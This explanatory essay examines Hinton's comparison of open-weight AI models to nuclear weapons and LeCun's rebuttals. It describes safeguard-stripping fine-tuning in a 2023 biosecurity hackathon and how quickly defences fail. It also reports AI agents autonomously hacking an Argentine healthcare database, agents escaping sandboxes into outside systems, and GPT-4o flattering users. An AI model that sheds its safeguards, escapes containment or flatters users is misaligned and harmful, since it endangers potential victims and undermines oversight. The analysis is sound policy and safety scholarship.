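# Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of open AI models to nuclear weapons

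## What Hinton has said about open models since leaving Google

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who spent most of his career on neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots. Since 2023 he has argued that companies should not publish the weights of their largest AI models, the numbers a model learns in training, and he has several times compared doing so to handing out nuclear weapons. The best-known version is a sentence he spoke in Toronto in February 2024 about buying such weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. Nearly everything he has said on the subject is short and spoken, often two or three sentences in a talk about something else, so other people have supplied much of what now passes for his argument.

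Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. He worked at Google for about a decade and left in May 2023, aged 75. He has contributed to two accounts of why. WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* presents the departure as a decision to "blow the whistle" (his phrase) on the danger of AI systems gaining control over people. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he called the story of the honest scientist who had to quit "a myth". He said he left because he was old and could no longer program well, and that only the exact timing had to do with wanting to talk about the risks at a particular meeting. He added that his boss had offered to let him stay, work on safety and say what he liked, but he declined because he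 thought anyone taking a company's money ends up censoring himself. Neither account involves a quarrel with Google. In the week he left, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that, for a company in a capitalist system, Google was behaving "as responsibly as you could expect".

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A neural network consists of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that pass signals to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. In an October 2025 interview with the comedian Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton suggested thinking of a weight as the number of votes one unit casts for or against another unit switching on.

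His example was a unit that detects a vertical edge in a picture. It receives signals from two columns of three pixels each, with large positive weights on the left column and large negative weights on the right. Suppose the weights are +1 and −1, and a bright pixel counts as 1 and a dark pixel as 0. If both columns are bright, the weighted signals add up to 3 − 3 = 0 and the unit does not fire. If the left column is bright and the right is dark, they add up to 3 and it fires. Six weights are enough for a very crude edge detector. A large language model has billions, and nobody sets them by hand. A training program adjusts them gradually as the network processes an enormous amount of text.

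That training program is fairly simple and, as Hinton told Stewart, contains hardly any knowledge about the world. The knowledge ends up in the weights, so publishing a model's weights differs from publishing a program's code. Programmers can read open-source software, find the faulty line and correct it. With ordinary software, Hinton said on the One Decision podcast, "you can go and change a few lines of code". A neural network has no such lines for its behaviour. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets a very large file of numbers. They can learn almost nothing by reading it, but they can run the model and train it further.

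Hinton usually says "open source" when he means open weights, as many people in the industry do. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, begs journalists to stop confusing the two. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) makes the same distinction for the opposite reason to Hinton's. The institute wants more openness than published weights provide, and compares the weights to the tip of an iceberg.

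Researchers call this further training fine-tuning. Somebody takes a foundation model, a large model that a company has trained at great cost on broad data, and trains it on a small set of examples of the task they care about. This costs a small fraction of what the original training did, because the expensive part is already done. A hospital might fine-tune a model to summarise patient notes, and a gang might fine-tune the same model to write fraudulent emails. Marcus compares this kind of later training to adopting an adult stray dog: the new owner can teach it something, but that isn't the same as having raised it. Hinton's argument depends on fine-tuning being able to change a model's behaviour a fair amount.

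Some of the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harm are in its weights, because developers train it to refuse certain requests. Others depend on the company running the model on its own computers, where it can watch how people use the model, block an account or withdraw the service. Publishing the weights removes this second kind for anyone who runs the model privately. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its model Kimi K3, and an article in Times Higher Education listed "nobody logging what you ask it" among the advantages of downloading them. Downloaded weights still include the trained refusals, but users can train the model to drop them, and no company can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

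### The remarks from May 2023 to January 2025

Hinton's first recorded warning about open models came in May 2023, within weeks of his leaving Google, when he lectured at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Meta had released its language model LLaMA to researchers early that year, the weights had leaked onto the internet in March, and developers were adapting them. According to Tech Monitor, Hinton said the danger of open source was "that it enables more crazies to do crazy things" with AI, and that open-sourcing everything would be "a very quick way to discover how [AI] can go wrong". He thought it might work out better if a few big companies, "preferably in several different countries", developed the technology and worked on ways to control it at the same time.

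Hinton did not yet compare open models to nuclear weapons in these remarks, and his reasoning was thin. He argued that more people with access means more people who will do something mad. He preferred big companies as what he took to be the lesser danger. In the same month, Fortune quoted him as saying that, as a socialist, he objected to private ownership "of the means of computation", and that Google's legal duty was to its shareholders. He was also tentative about his preference ("might work out better"), more so than in anything he said later.

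Hinton introduced the comparison to nuclear weapons on X (formerly Twitter) on about 31 October 2023. LeCun, then at Meta, had asked whether open source could have prevented Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films, from taking over. Hinton replied, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." The text survives in press reports such as Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*. *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* also includes his second sentence, usually left out, which said in effect that all should be well because the good guys "will always have bigger ones than the bad guys". LeCun answered that he did not see how the analogy was relevant.

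In the post, Hinton was sarcastically mocking two claims: that openness makes a dangerous technology safer, and that well-meaning people will always be ahead of ill-meaning ones. That is a narrower target than people tend to assume. He didn't mention weights or fine-tuning, and he gave no reason to think AI models are dangerous in the way bombs are, so the post leaves out most of what an argument against open models would need.

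Hinton explained his objection to open models on 9 February 2024 at Remarkable, a conference in Toronto run by the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024) reported the talk in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, an article for the business newspaper The Logic. "Open-sourcing big models," Hinton said, "is like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack." He went on, "Bad actors can then fine-tune them for all sorts of bad things." He also said he had not signed the 2023 petition for a pause because he didn't think slowing AI down would solve the problem. According to the newspaper, he wanted regulators to concentrate on restricting open models instead.

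The report has a flaw that affects any account relying on it. Balakrishnan and McIntyre wrote that Hinton urged regulators to focus on closing off the "source code" of large language models, but the reason he gave was fine-tuning, which requires the weights. Someone with only a big model's program code would have to pay for the entire training run before having anything to misuse. Neither "source code" nor the headline's "call to ban" appears in the words the reporters quote from Hinton. Tech Monitor had made a similar mistake the year before, describing his worry as one about "code" and the LLaMA leak as a leak of source code.

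Hinton mentioned the weights himself in August 2024, in a keynote at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* (Buntz, 2024), an article in the magazine R&D World, quotes him on the release of large models' weights: "I just think that's crazy". He added that cyber criminals "grab those weights and fine-tune it". The article says that training such a model can cost upwards of $100 million, far more than most criminal groups could spend. It does not quote Hinton for the figure, so it is safer to treat it as the reporter's context. Still, the quotations and the figure together suggest a fuller argument, that someone else pays for the expensive training and the criminal starts from the trained model.

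The most reliable source is *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, published by the Nobel Prize organisation, which interviewed him in Stockholm on 6 December 2024. Listing ways people might misuse AI in the near term, he mentioned cyber-attacks and then the design of viruses like the one that causes Covid. He expected designing such viruses to become relatively easy soon, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". He added, "It gets much easier if you release the weights of a large model." People could fine-tune such a model, he said, and companies were now releasing weights, "which I think is crazy". The passage doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it states his objection more clearly than his famous line does. A few minutes later he explained that neural networks are "not computer programs at all", because their structure comes from data and nobody programmed it.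 He didn't connect the two points, but together they rule out the "source code" reading.

Hinton has named different people who might misuse open models. He spoke of "crazies" in Cambridge, bad actors in Toronto, cyber criminals in Las Vegas and a lone madman with a virus in Stockholm. Since February 2024, he has consistently described fine-tuning as the way they would cause harm.

In January 2025 Hinton changed his nuclear comparison, likening the trained weights to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. He added that it was already too late, because Meta had released weights. This comparison is better than the Radio Shack one because it treats the weights as an ingredient that still needs further work, but it is also the worst documented of his remarks. The words circulate as a repost without the original conversation. One possible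 source is *Why the Godfather of AI Now Fears His Creation* (2025), an episode of the podcast Theories of Everything that Curt Jaimungal released on 18 January. Its chapters include the existential threat of AI, the rise of AI in China and the future of AI development, and the remark would fit under any of them. Only the month and subject connect the episode to the remark, so the attribution is unconfirmed, and the exact wording is less reliable than that of the Toronto or Stockholm remarks.

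### April 2025 and after

Even if Hinton thought in January that it was too late, he was still objecting in the spring. Brook Silva-Braga of CBS interviewed him in Toronto in April 2025, and CBS (2025) gives 26 April as the air date. Techmeme's *Geoffrey Hinton fears AI companies are under-investing in safety research* (2025), a one-sentence summary of the interview, lists among his fears that companies are sharing model weights while pushing for less regulation. The wording is Techmeme's, but this is his latest traceable remark on open weights.

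Nuclear weapons came up again in Hinton's One Decision interview of July 2025, when Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, asked about a disarmament treaty for AI. Hinton thought such a treaty impossible. He said the biggest difference was that "AI is mostly very good", whereas nuclear weapons are "only good for blowing things up", and that AI development would be much harder to monitor. This did not retract his Radio Shack remark, because he was talking about halting the development of AI and had not been asked about publishing models. He had also likened an AI takeover to nuclear war on WNYC in 2023, because everybody would lose, and in July 2025 he cited the Cold War as proof that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger. Those comparisons concern what governments have in common, whereas the one about open models concerns who can get access to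 the technology, so it has to be judged separately.

Hinton's interviews in the autumn of 2026 made news for topics other than open models. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a podcast from 6 October, leads with his wish for something like drug approval before companies release frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, reports Hinton's reply to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. On 20 November Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down. In the Toronto talk, by contrast, he had thought a slowdown unworkable and proposed restrictions on open models instead.

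Kimi K3, free to download since the summer of 2026, scores "within a whisker" of the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks, according to the Times Higher Education article. Hinton's traceable remarks on open weights all predate Kimi K3, and the models available when he made them were much weaker.

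## Why he compares trained weights to fissile material

The principle of a simple nuclear bomb has been public for decades, and many countries have engineers who could work out the rest. Most of those countries lack the fissile material. Making it takes an industrial plant that is expensive to build and hard to hide, so efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrate on controlling the material. In his remark of January 2025, Hinton starts from that fact and looks for the same bottleneck in AI.

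Hinton sees the foundation model as AI's equivalent of fissile material. By his figures, training one costs between $100 million and $1 billion, more than a fraud gang or a lone fanatic can afford, and he considers this cost the main constraint on bad actors. When a company publishes its weights, anyone can get the trained model for free and has to pay only for fine-tuning, which is cheap. Hinton's own remarks were less systematic than this summary.

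Hinton's line about selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack leaves out the expensive step, which his argument depends on for its force. Someone who buys a finished weapon has nothing left to do. But in the talk that The Logic reported, Hinton went straight on to fine-tuning, which fits an ingredient better than a finished bomb. The comparison to fissile material also requires a weaker claim, since a downloaded model doesn't have to be a weapon any more than enriched uranium does. Governments guard uranium because whoever has it is already past the hardest part of making a bomb.

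Even so, the argument has limits. A price of $1 billion stops gangs, but many governments could pay it. The argument also works best where the model supplies most of what an attacker needs, which is plausible for fraud and hacking because they happen on computers. Making a biological virus also requires a laboratory and the skill to work in it, and those stay scarce however many models companies release.

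Closed models also don't keep their lead for long. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the institute's American counterpart, placed Kimi K3, another open model, significantly below the newest closed models. A criminal who downloads weights therefore gets something like what the leading companies were selling half a year ago. How much that matters depends on what models of that age can do, which also increases every few months.

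### Dividing the costs

For the cheap end of the comparison, the best-known figure comes from Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They reported that it cost $200 to fine-tune Meta's Llama-2-70B, then the largest model with public weights, into a version that ignored its safety training. Dividing Hinton's training costs by that figure gives

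$100 million ÷ $200 = 500,000

$1 billion ÷ $200 = 5,000,000

so the last step costs somewhere between a five-hundred-thousandth and a five-millionth of the step before it.

Those numbers come from two different models. Hinton was talking about the largest models of 2025, and Llama-2-70B was much cheaper to train. Meta reported that training it took 1,720,320 hours of high-end graphics processor time. With eight processors to a rented server, that is 215,040 server-hours, which would cost between $3.2 million and $5.4 million at $15 to $25 an hour. Gopal and colleagues round this to $3–6 million. Dividing their range by $200 gives a ratio of 15,000 to 30,000, far below half a million.

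Larger models also cost more to fine-tune, so $200 is too low for a model as expensive to train as those Hinton describes. But even if fine-tuning cost a thousand times as much, or $200,000, the original training would still have cost at least 500 times that by Hinton's figures.

The ratio shows that money is no real obstacle to fine-tuning a model once somebody else has paid to train it. It doesn't measure how dangerous the result is, since fine-tuning a model for a harmless task, such as writing sonnets, would produce much the same ratio. It also leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, and the largest models need far more than a home computer. Nor does it show what the $200 paid for, which in this case was a model that was willing to answer rather than one that knew more.

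### The 2023 hackathon

Gopal and colleagues, most of them at MIT or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested how much such a model would help someone planning mass murder. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to play a terrorist trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose that virus because it killed tens of millions of people at the time but probably wouldn't spread today, since people now have immunity from its descendants.

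Participants put their questions to two versions of Llama-2-70B. One was Meta's chat version, with its safeguards in place. The other, which the researchers called "Spicy", started from a version that outside developers had already fine-tuned to answer anything. Participants had to make their pretended intentions obvious, although a real terrorist would lie. The researchers required this because they wanted to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and the imperfect safeguards of 2023 could at least detect a blatant request.

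Eleven of the 17 strictly followed that instruction. Meta's model almost always refused them, while the altered model nearly always tried to help, sometimes after a remark about ethics. Within one to three hours, several participants had learned that the project would be feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. None had gathered enough information to obtain the virus, although one came very close. The altered model also invented references and facts, and participants lost a lot of time chasing them. All but one said the altered model had been much more helpful than Meta's.

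The researchers concluded from this that even perfect safeguards would not help once a sufficiently capable model's weights were public. They made their own nuclear comparison, observing that societies do not share access to nuclear reactors even though outside experiments might improve them. But their warning was about later models, and they conceded that those of 2023 had arguably not yet reached the point where open release does more harm than good.

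Jeff Kaufman, who worked with some of the researchers at SecureBio, criticised the paper within days. In *Public Weights?* (2023), he wrote that it was "undecided" between two claims. The first, which he thought the paper showed pretty well, is that publishing weights lets others strip out the safeguards easily. The second is that a stripped model already helps people towards causing a pandemic. To test the second claim, Kaufman wanted a comparison group without a language model, since the participants could also search the web and nobody knows how far they would have got with that alone. He guessed that such a group would do quite a bit worse, but noted that a prediction market put the chance of this at only 17%.

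Kaufman's criticism holds. The researchers had already said they were not claiming the information was unavailable elsewhere, only that a model makes it quicker to find and understand. But testing that claim requires a comparison with people working without the model, and the hackathon compared only two versions of the same model. It therefore could not measure marginal risk, the harm a released model adds to what people could already do without it. It did establish that a few hundred dollars could turn a model that refused into one that complied, which is the narrower point that the last step of Hinton's argument needs. Kaufman did not defend open release, either. He expected good public models within a few years and could not see how to avoid disaster unless somebody invented safeguards that users can't easily remove.

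### How long safeguards last now

Researchers have since tried to invent defences that survive hostile fine-tuning. They usually measure success by the number of fine-tuning steps a defence withstands, where one step is a single adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading methods of safety training, and of making a model "unlearn" dangerous material, have consistently failed within dozens of steps. Papers that propose tougher defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last for several hundred steps, and those that survive longer tend to leave the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

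*A Few Steps Further* (2026) finds that six defences erode as hostile training continues, which helps explain why inventors and attackers report different results. A defence may pass a test of fixed length, but an attacker can keep training for longer, and most attackers who can afford 100 steps can also afford 1,000. Casper and colleagues estimate that even several thousand steps would take perhaps a few minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are less sure how hard it is to obtain suitable training examples, which might delay some people. Present evidence suggests that developers can make the last step more of a nuisance but have not made it expensive.

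People often take this step. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, and the site had flagged only about one in six as breaking its content policy. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original altered models published there between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 repackaged copies. About 89 new originals appeared each month before November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

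The two counts used different methods and periods, so the smaller number of originals in 2026 doesn't mean a decline. Both probably contain mistakes; 10a Labs used a language model to sort its candidates, and no person checked the results. More importantly, many of the altered models are far smaller than the "big models" Hinton objects to. In the 10a Labs count, 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough for a laptop or a home graphics card, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The counts show how easy and popular the alteration is, but not that anyone has used an altered model to do harm.

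### Removing refusals and adding ability

When Hinton says that bad actors will fine-tune models "for all sorts of bad things", he doesn't distinguish between removing a model's refusals and teaching it to do something new. Removing refusals is easier, because the knowledge is already in the weights. According to Gopal and colleagues, Meta's version of Llama-2-70B had the same abilities as the altered one, but users had to trick it laboriously to get at them.

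Adding ability is harder, because models acquire most of their knowledge during the original, expensive training. Before the hackathon in the same study, the researchers spent another $20 training the altered model on published virology papers, and it did not become noticeably more accurate or capable. One cheap attempt on one old model can't show what a richer or more skilful group could do, but it is a reason not to assume that a few dollars of fine-tuning will turn any model into an expert.

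This distinction supports Hinton's comparison in one way. If the ability comes from the costly training, then the weights are the scarce ingredient, and fine-tuning only removes the restrictions on using it. But the distinction also suggests a precaution that isn't possible with uranium. A developer could leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the published weights wouldn't contain the ability bad actors want. Casper and colleagues report that removing whole fields of science from the data has produced more durable safeguards than training a model to refuse, with some filtered models withstanding thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The results vary, however, and one attempt at filtering OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective. A model that never learned a subject can also answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook. Hacking knowledge is also hard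 to filter out, because it overlaps so much with the knowledge needed to write and repair software.

Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight successor to Kimi K3. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material scattered through the general training data and to security exercises among the practice tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming work. It then gave the resulting model three attempts at each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in real software.

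Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the older Kimi K3 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still gained 47.7 percentage points on Kimi K3, compared with 57.2 without the cuts, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement.

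That is weak support for filtering as an answer to Hinton, at least for hacking. The model gained the ability along with general programming skill, and most of it remained even without the obvious material. The scores also cover only the model as Moonshot released it, so they don't measure how much of the missing 9.5 points an outsider could restore by fine-tuning it on the kind of material the company had removed. The released model can already do the other 81% of the tasks without fine-tuning.

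### A file that nobody can use up

Unlike fissile material, trained weights can be copied, which makes Hinton's case more serious. Uranium is a physical substance that a state can guard. A bomb uses it up, and a theft leaves less in the stockpile. Copying a set of weights leaves the original intact, so many people can fine-tune the same model for different purposes without depleting it.

A batch of uranium can supply only a limited number of bombs, whereas released weights can supply everyone who wants them for as long as anyone keeps a copy. The developer therefore has to judge correctly what people it will never hear of will do with the weights, and what later techniques will make possible. Casper and colleagues point out that further training and longer reasoning can raise a model well above the abilities its developer advertised, so tests at release may understate what people will eventually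 do with it.

Mistakes in released weights are also permanent. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Taking down a web page doesn't help much either. One account in the 10a Labs count had published 936 repackaged models before it disappeared from Hugging Face, and copies of them are still circulating elsewhere. Guarding a uranium store remains useful after some has gone missing, because nobody else has the uranium still inside. Once the first copy of a model's weights gets out, guarding the original no longer works, and regulators have very little left to control.

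Unlimited copying also weakens the objection to some releases. Once a model is available to everybody, publishing a second model of the same ability adds little to what bad actors can do. Hinton came close to admitting this when he said that it was already too late. His argument then applies mainly to models more capable than anything people can already download. Moonshot uses a different threshold. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models, so an open model could stay well behind it and still be the most capable one a criminal can get for free. Kimi K3.1 Pro was not the most capable open model on Moonshot's hacking test, since DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored higher, at 85.7%.

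## How LeCun and other critics answered

Yann LeCun, Hinton's fellow Turing Award winner, worked under him in Toronto early in his career. He was Meta's chief AI scientist when he and Hinton argued about the nuclear comparison, and has since left to found AMI Labs. At Meta he campaigned for open models. By his account, in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Meta's leaders debated every week whether to release Llama 2, and he and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued vehemently for it until Mark Zuckerberg agreed. According to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*, he also urged a Senate committee in September 2023 to favour the free exchange of "trained models" as well as code. He and Hinton were therefore both talking about weights, so confusion over the term "open source" doesn't explain their disagreement.

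### What bombs and models are for

In reply to Hinton's sarcastic post on X, LeCun said that "AI is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities", according to Benzinga. *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (Wodecki, 2024) reports that he repeated the point at a festival in Cannes in February 2024, just before Hinton's Radio Shack remark, and called the nuclear analogy "ridiculous". He was disagreeing with Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 petition for a pause. Brakel had listed open-source nuclear research among the things humanity handles with care. LeCun gave the same answer again in AsianFin's *Meta AI Chief Says Artificial Intelligence is Not a Nuclear Bomb*, an undated interview probably from late May 2024.

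A technology's purpose doesn't determine how people will use it. LeCun accepted this in Cannes, where he said that any powerful technology can be used for good or bad. He therefore needs evidence about how much good and how much bad will result, which the designers' intentions can't provide.

Francesca Rossi, IBM's head of AI ethics, objected on the same panel that a nuclear weapon is one specific application of a wider technology, while people can apply AI in many ways. On her view, a bomb would correspond to something like a finished hacking tool, and AI to nuclear technology as a whole, including power stations and radiotherapy.

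Rossi's objection works well against Hinton's Radio Shack line, but less well against his later comparison with fissile material, because uranium also has peaceful uses. In 2024 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted this among the real similarities between the two technologies. But uranium's peaceful and military uses are easier to separate, which favours the critics. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to about 3–5%, and weapons usually need about 90%, so inspectors can allow a country the first and forbid it the second. A company that publishes a general-purpose model gives hospitals and fraud gangs the same file. If it withholds the file, hospitals lose it too, and far more people have a use for a language model than for uranium.

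Hinton has conceded LeCun's premise. A month before his One Decision interview of July 2025, he said on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO (*Godfather of AI*, 2025) that the atomic bomb "was really only good for one thing", whereas AI would be magnificent in healthcare and education and useful to almost any industry with data. He wasn't discussing open weights on either occasion, but the concession weakens his position on them, because the more good AI can do, the more people lose when a company keeps a model closed. In his short remarks on open weights, Hinton mentions only the harm.

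### How dangerous released models are

LeCun also thinks the danger is small. He told AsianFin that AI is "not that dangerous" and that he would still favour open-sourcing it once it was powerful enough to affect humanity. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he called the risk from chatbots "tiny" and said people had been using them for two years without much bad happening. He added that Meta had to release its models carefully, for reasons of safety and liability. A year later, in a United Nations speech transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he addressed Hinton's kind of worry directly, saying that people widely overstate the danger of criminals using AI for hacking or for bioweapon recipes.

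Later events have weakened that claim for hacking. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attackers use software security firms developed to test their clients' defences. The software lets a language model search for weaknesses and exploit them on its own. The attackers run it with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to AI services. Some victims suffered outages, and others lost control of their systems.

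Johnson also quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that hand decisions to AI agents. In one attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker chose the target and asked the model for a way in. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that lets outsiders send commands to a database.

In Hinton's account, bad actors fine-tune the model first. But Loui said that the safeguards of older open models, such as DeepSeek's, are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who fails can start a new session and try again. Fine-tuning may therefore be unnecessary for this sort of crime.

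The NCSC's findings also support LeCun in part. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, but ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Such break-ins do real damage, but far less than the destruction of a city. Some attackers also use resold access to AI services, so withholding every set of weights wouldn't have stopped them all.

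Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, expects much worse. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he warned in November that within a year open-weight models could pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people, because users could strip out the safeguards and make biological weapons. His forecast concerns models that nobody has released yet, so the autumn's break-ins neither confirm nor refute it.

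LeCun hasn't changed his mind. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent cases of AI agents breaking into outside companies' systems. He blamed the AI companies for "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments in which they test their models. Those cases involved out-of-control agents rather than criminals, and he may well be right about the cause. But if safety depends on the competence of whoever runs the model, that is a problem for his defense of open weights, which anybody can run.

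### Marginal risk

The NCSC's report shows that criminals use open models, but not how much crime there would be without them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging releases by this difference, the marginal risk that the 2023 hackathon couldn't measure:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

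If a fraudster could have written the same email with an older model, or with no model, the email doesn't count as a risk added by the new model. Kapoor and colleagues found in March 2024 that existing research was not good enough to estimate this added risk for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. That has hardly changed: Casper and colleagues still call the added risk unclear, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), from November, says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with existing tools and closed models.

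OpenAI made such a comparison before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It tested the model's practical knowledge of biological lab work, including how to troubleshoot failed experiments. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. On this test, the release added very little to what anyone could already download. The marginal risk was small partly because the models already available were so good. The best models, including open ones, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

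This is a weakness of the method when companies apply it one release at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each new open model raises the expected harm by 5% over what the previous one made possible. After ten releases the harm has grown by a factor of

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

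or 63%, and every one of the ten developers could truthfully have said that its own model made little difference.

The result also depends on what counts as already available. Comparing an open model with the best closed ones makes sense only if people can use the closed ones for crime. Hinton's objection relies on the companies' safeguards mostly preventing this. The trade in resold access suggests that those safeguards sometimes fail, though nobody has measured how often.

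Marginal risk is still a better argument for LeCun than his assurance that AI isn't very dangerous, because he could use it to defend releasing even a dangerous model.

### Whether openness helps the defenders

LeCun goes further and argues that openness makes AI safer. In Cannes he said that it lets more people examine the code. When Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic asked him for evidence in July 2025, he pointed to the software that runs the internet, much of it open source, where more people look for bugs and developers fix them faster. Hinton mocked this idea on X, along with the belief that the good guys will always have the bigger weapons.

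The experience with software carries over only partly. A flaw found in Linux, the open-source operating system, endangers the people who run it, so they have every reason to install the correction. If a published model is found to help with fraud, the danger is to the fraudster's victims, and the fraudster keeps the old version because he has no reason to install one that refuses.

A more promising version of LeCun's argument is that open models help people defend everything else. A small company could use a free model to find holes in its own systems before a criminal does. AI in general is speeding up this work. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month.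 He doesn't say how much open models contributed.

Defenders are also at a disadvantage, as David Chismon of the NCSC explained in September. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and the attacker loses little when an attempt fails. A defender's AI has to act on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action. Chismon concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can" (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

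LeCun is right only if defenders turn their better models into protection before attackers use the free ones. Hinton is right if a free model makes possible even one kind of catastrophe that defenders with a better model can neither prevent nor repair. Which of them is right probably varies by field. LeCun has a reasonable case in hacking, because known precautions stop nearly everything the NCSC has seen, though many organisations don't take them.

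Biological attacks are a harder case for LeCun's argument, because protecting a population takes months even with a fast vaccine. A bigger weapon protects a country if its enemies fear retaliation, and Hinton told The Diary Of A CEO that this fear might restrain governments from making viruses. He was more worried about "one crazy guy with a grudge", or a small cult with a few million dollars to spend. Threats of retaliation are unlikely to deter either.

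### Who should control the models

LeCun wants open models mainly for political reasons. He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and he thinks it would be dangerous for a handful of American and Chinese companies to own them all. He wants many assistants, with different languages, values and biases, for the same reason that a democracy needs a varied press. Most countries can't afford to train a leading model, but even small countries and universities could afford to fine-tune an open one. The low cost of fine-tuning alarms Hinton because cyber criminals could afford it too.

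LeCun often likens restrictions on AI to the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press. He made the comparison in Cannes, and again in June 2026 when the United States blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). It fits a model that only provides information, and LeCun does describe language models as a way of spreading knowledge rather than creating it. It fits less well with the agent in Argentina, which carried out the break-in itself instead of leaving the work to a reader, as a book does. In his UN speech, LeCun also allowed that models can invent things "a little bit" in mathematics and in coding, the skill that hacking depends on.

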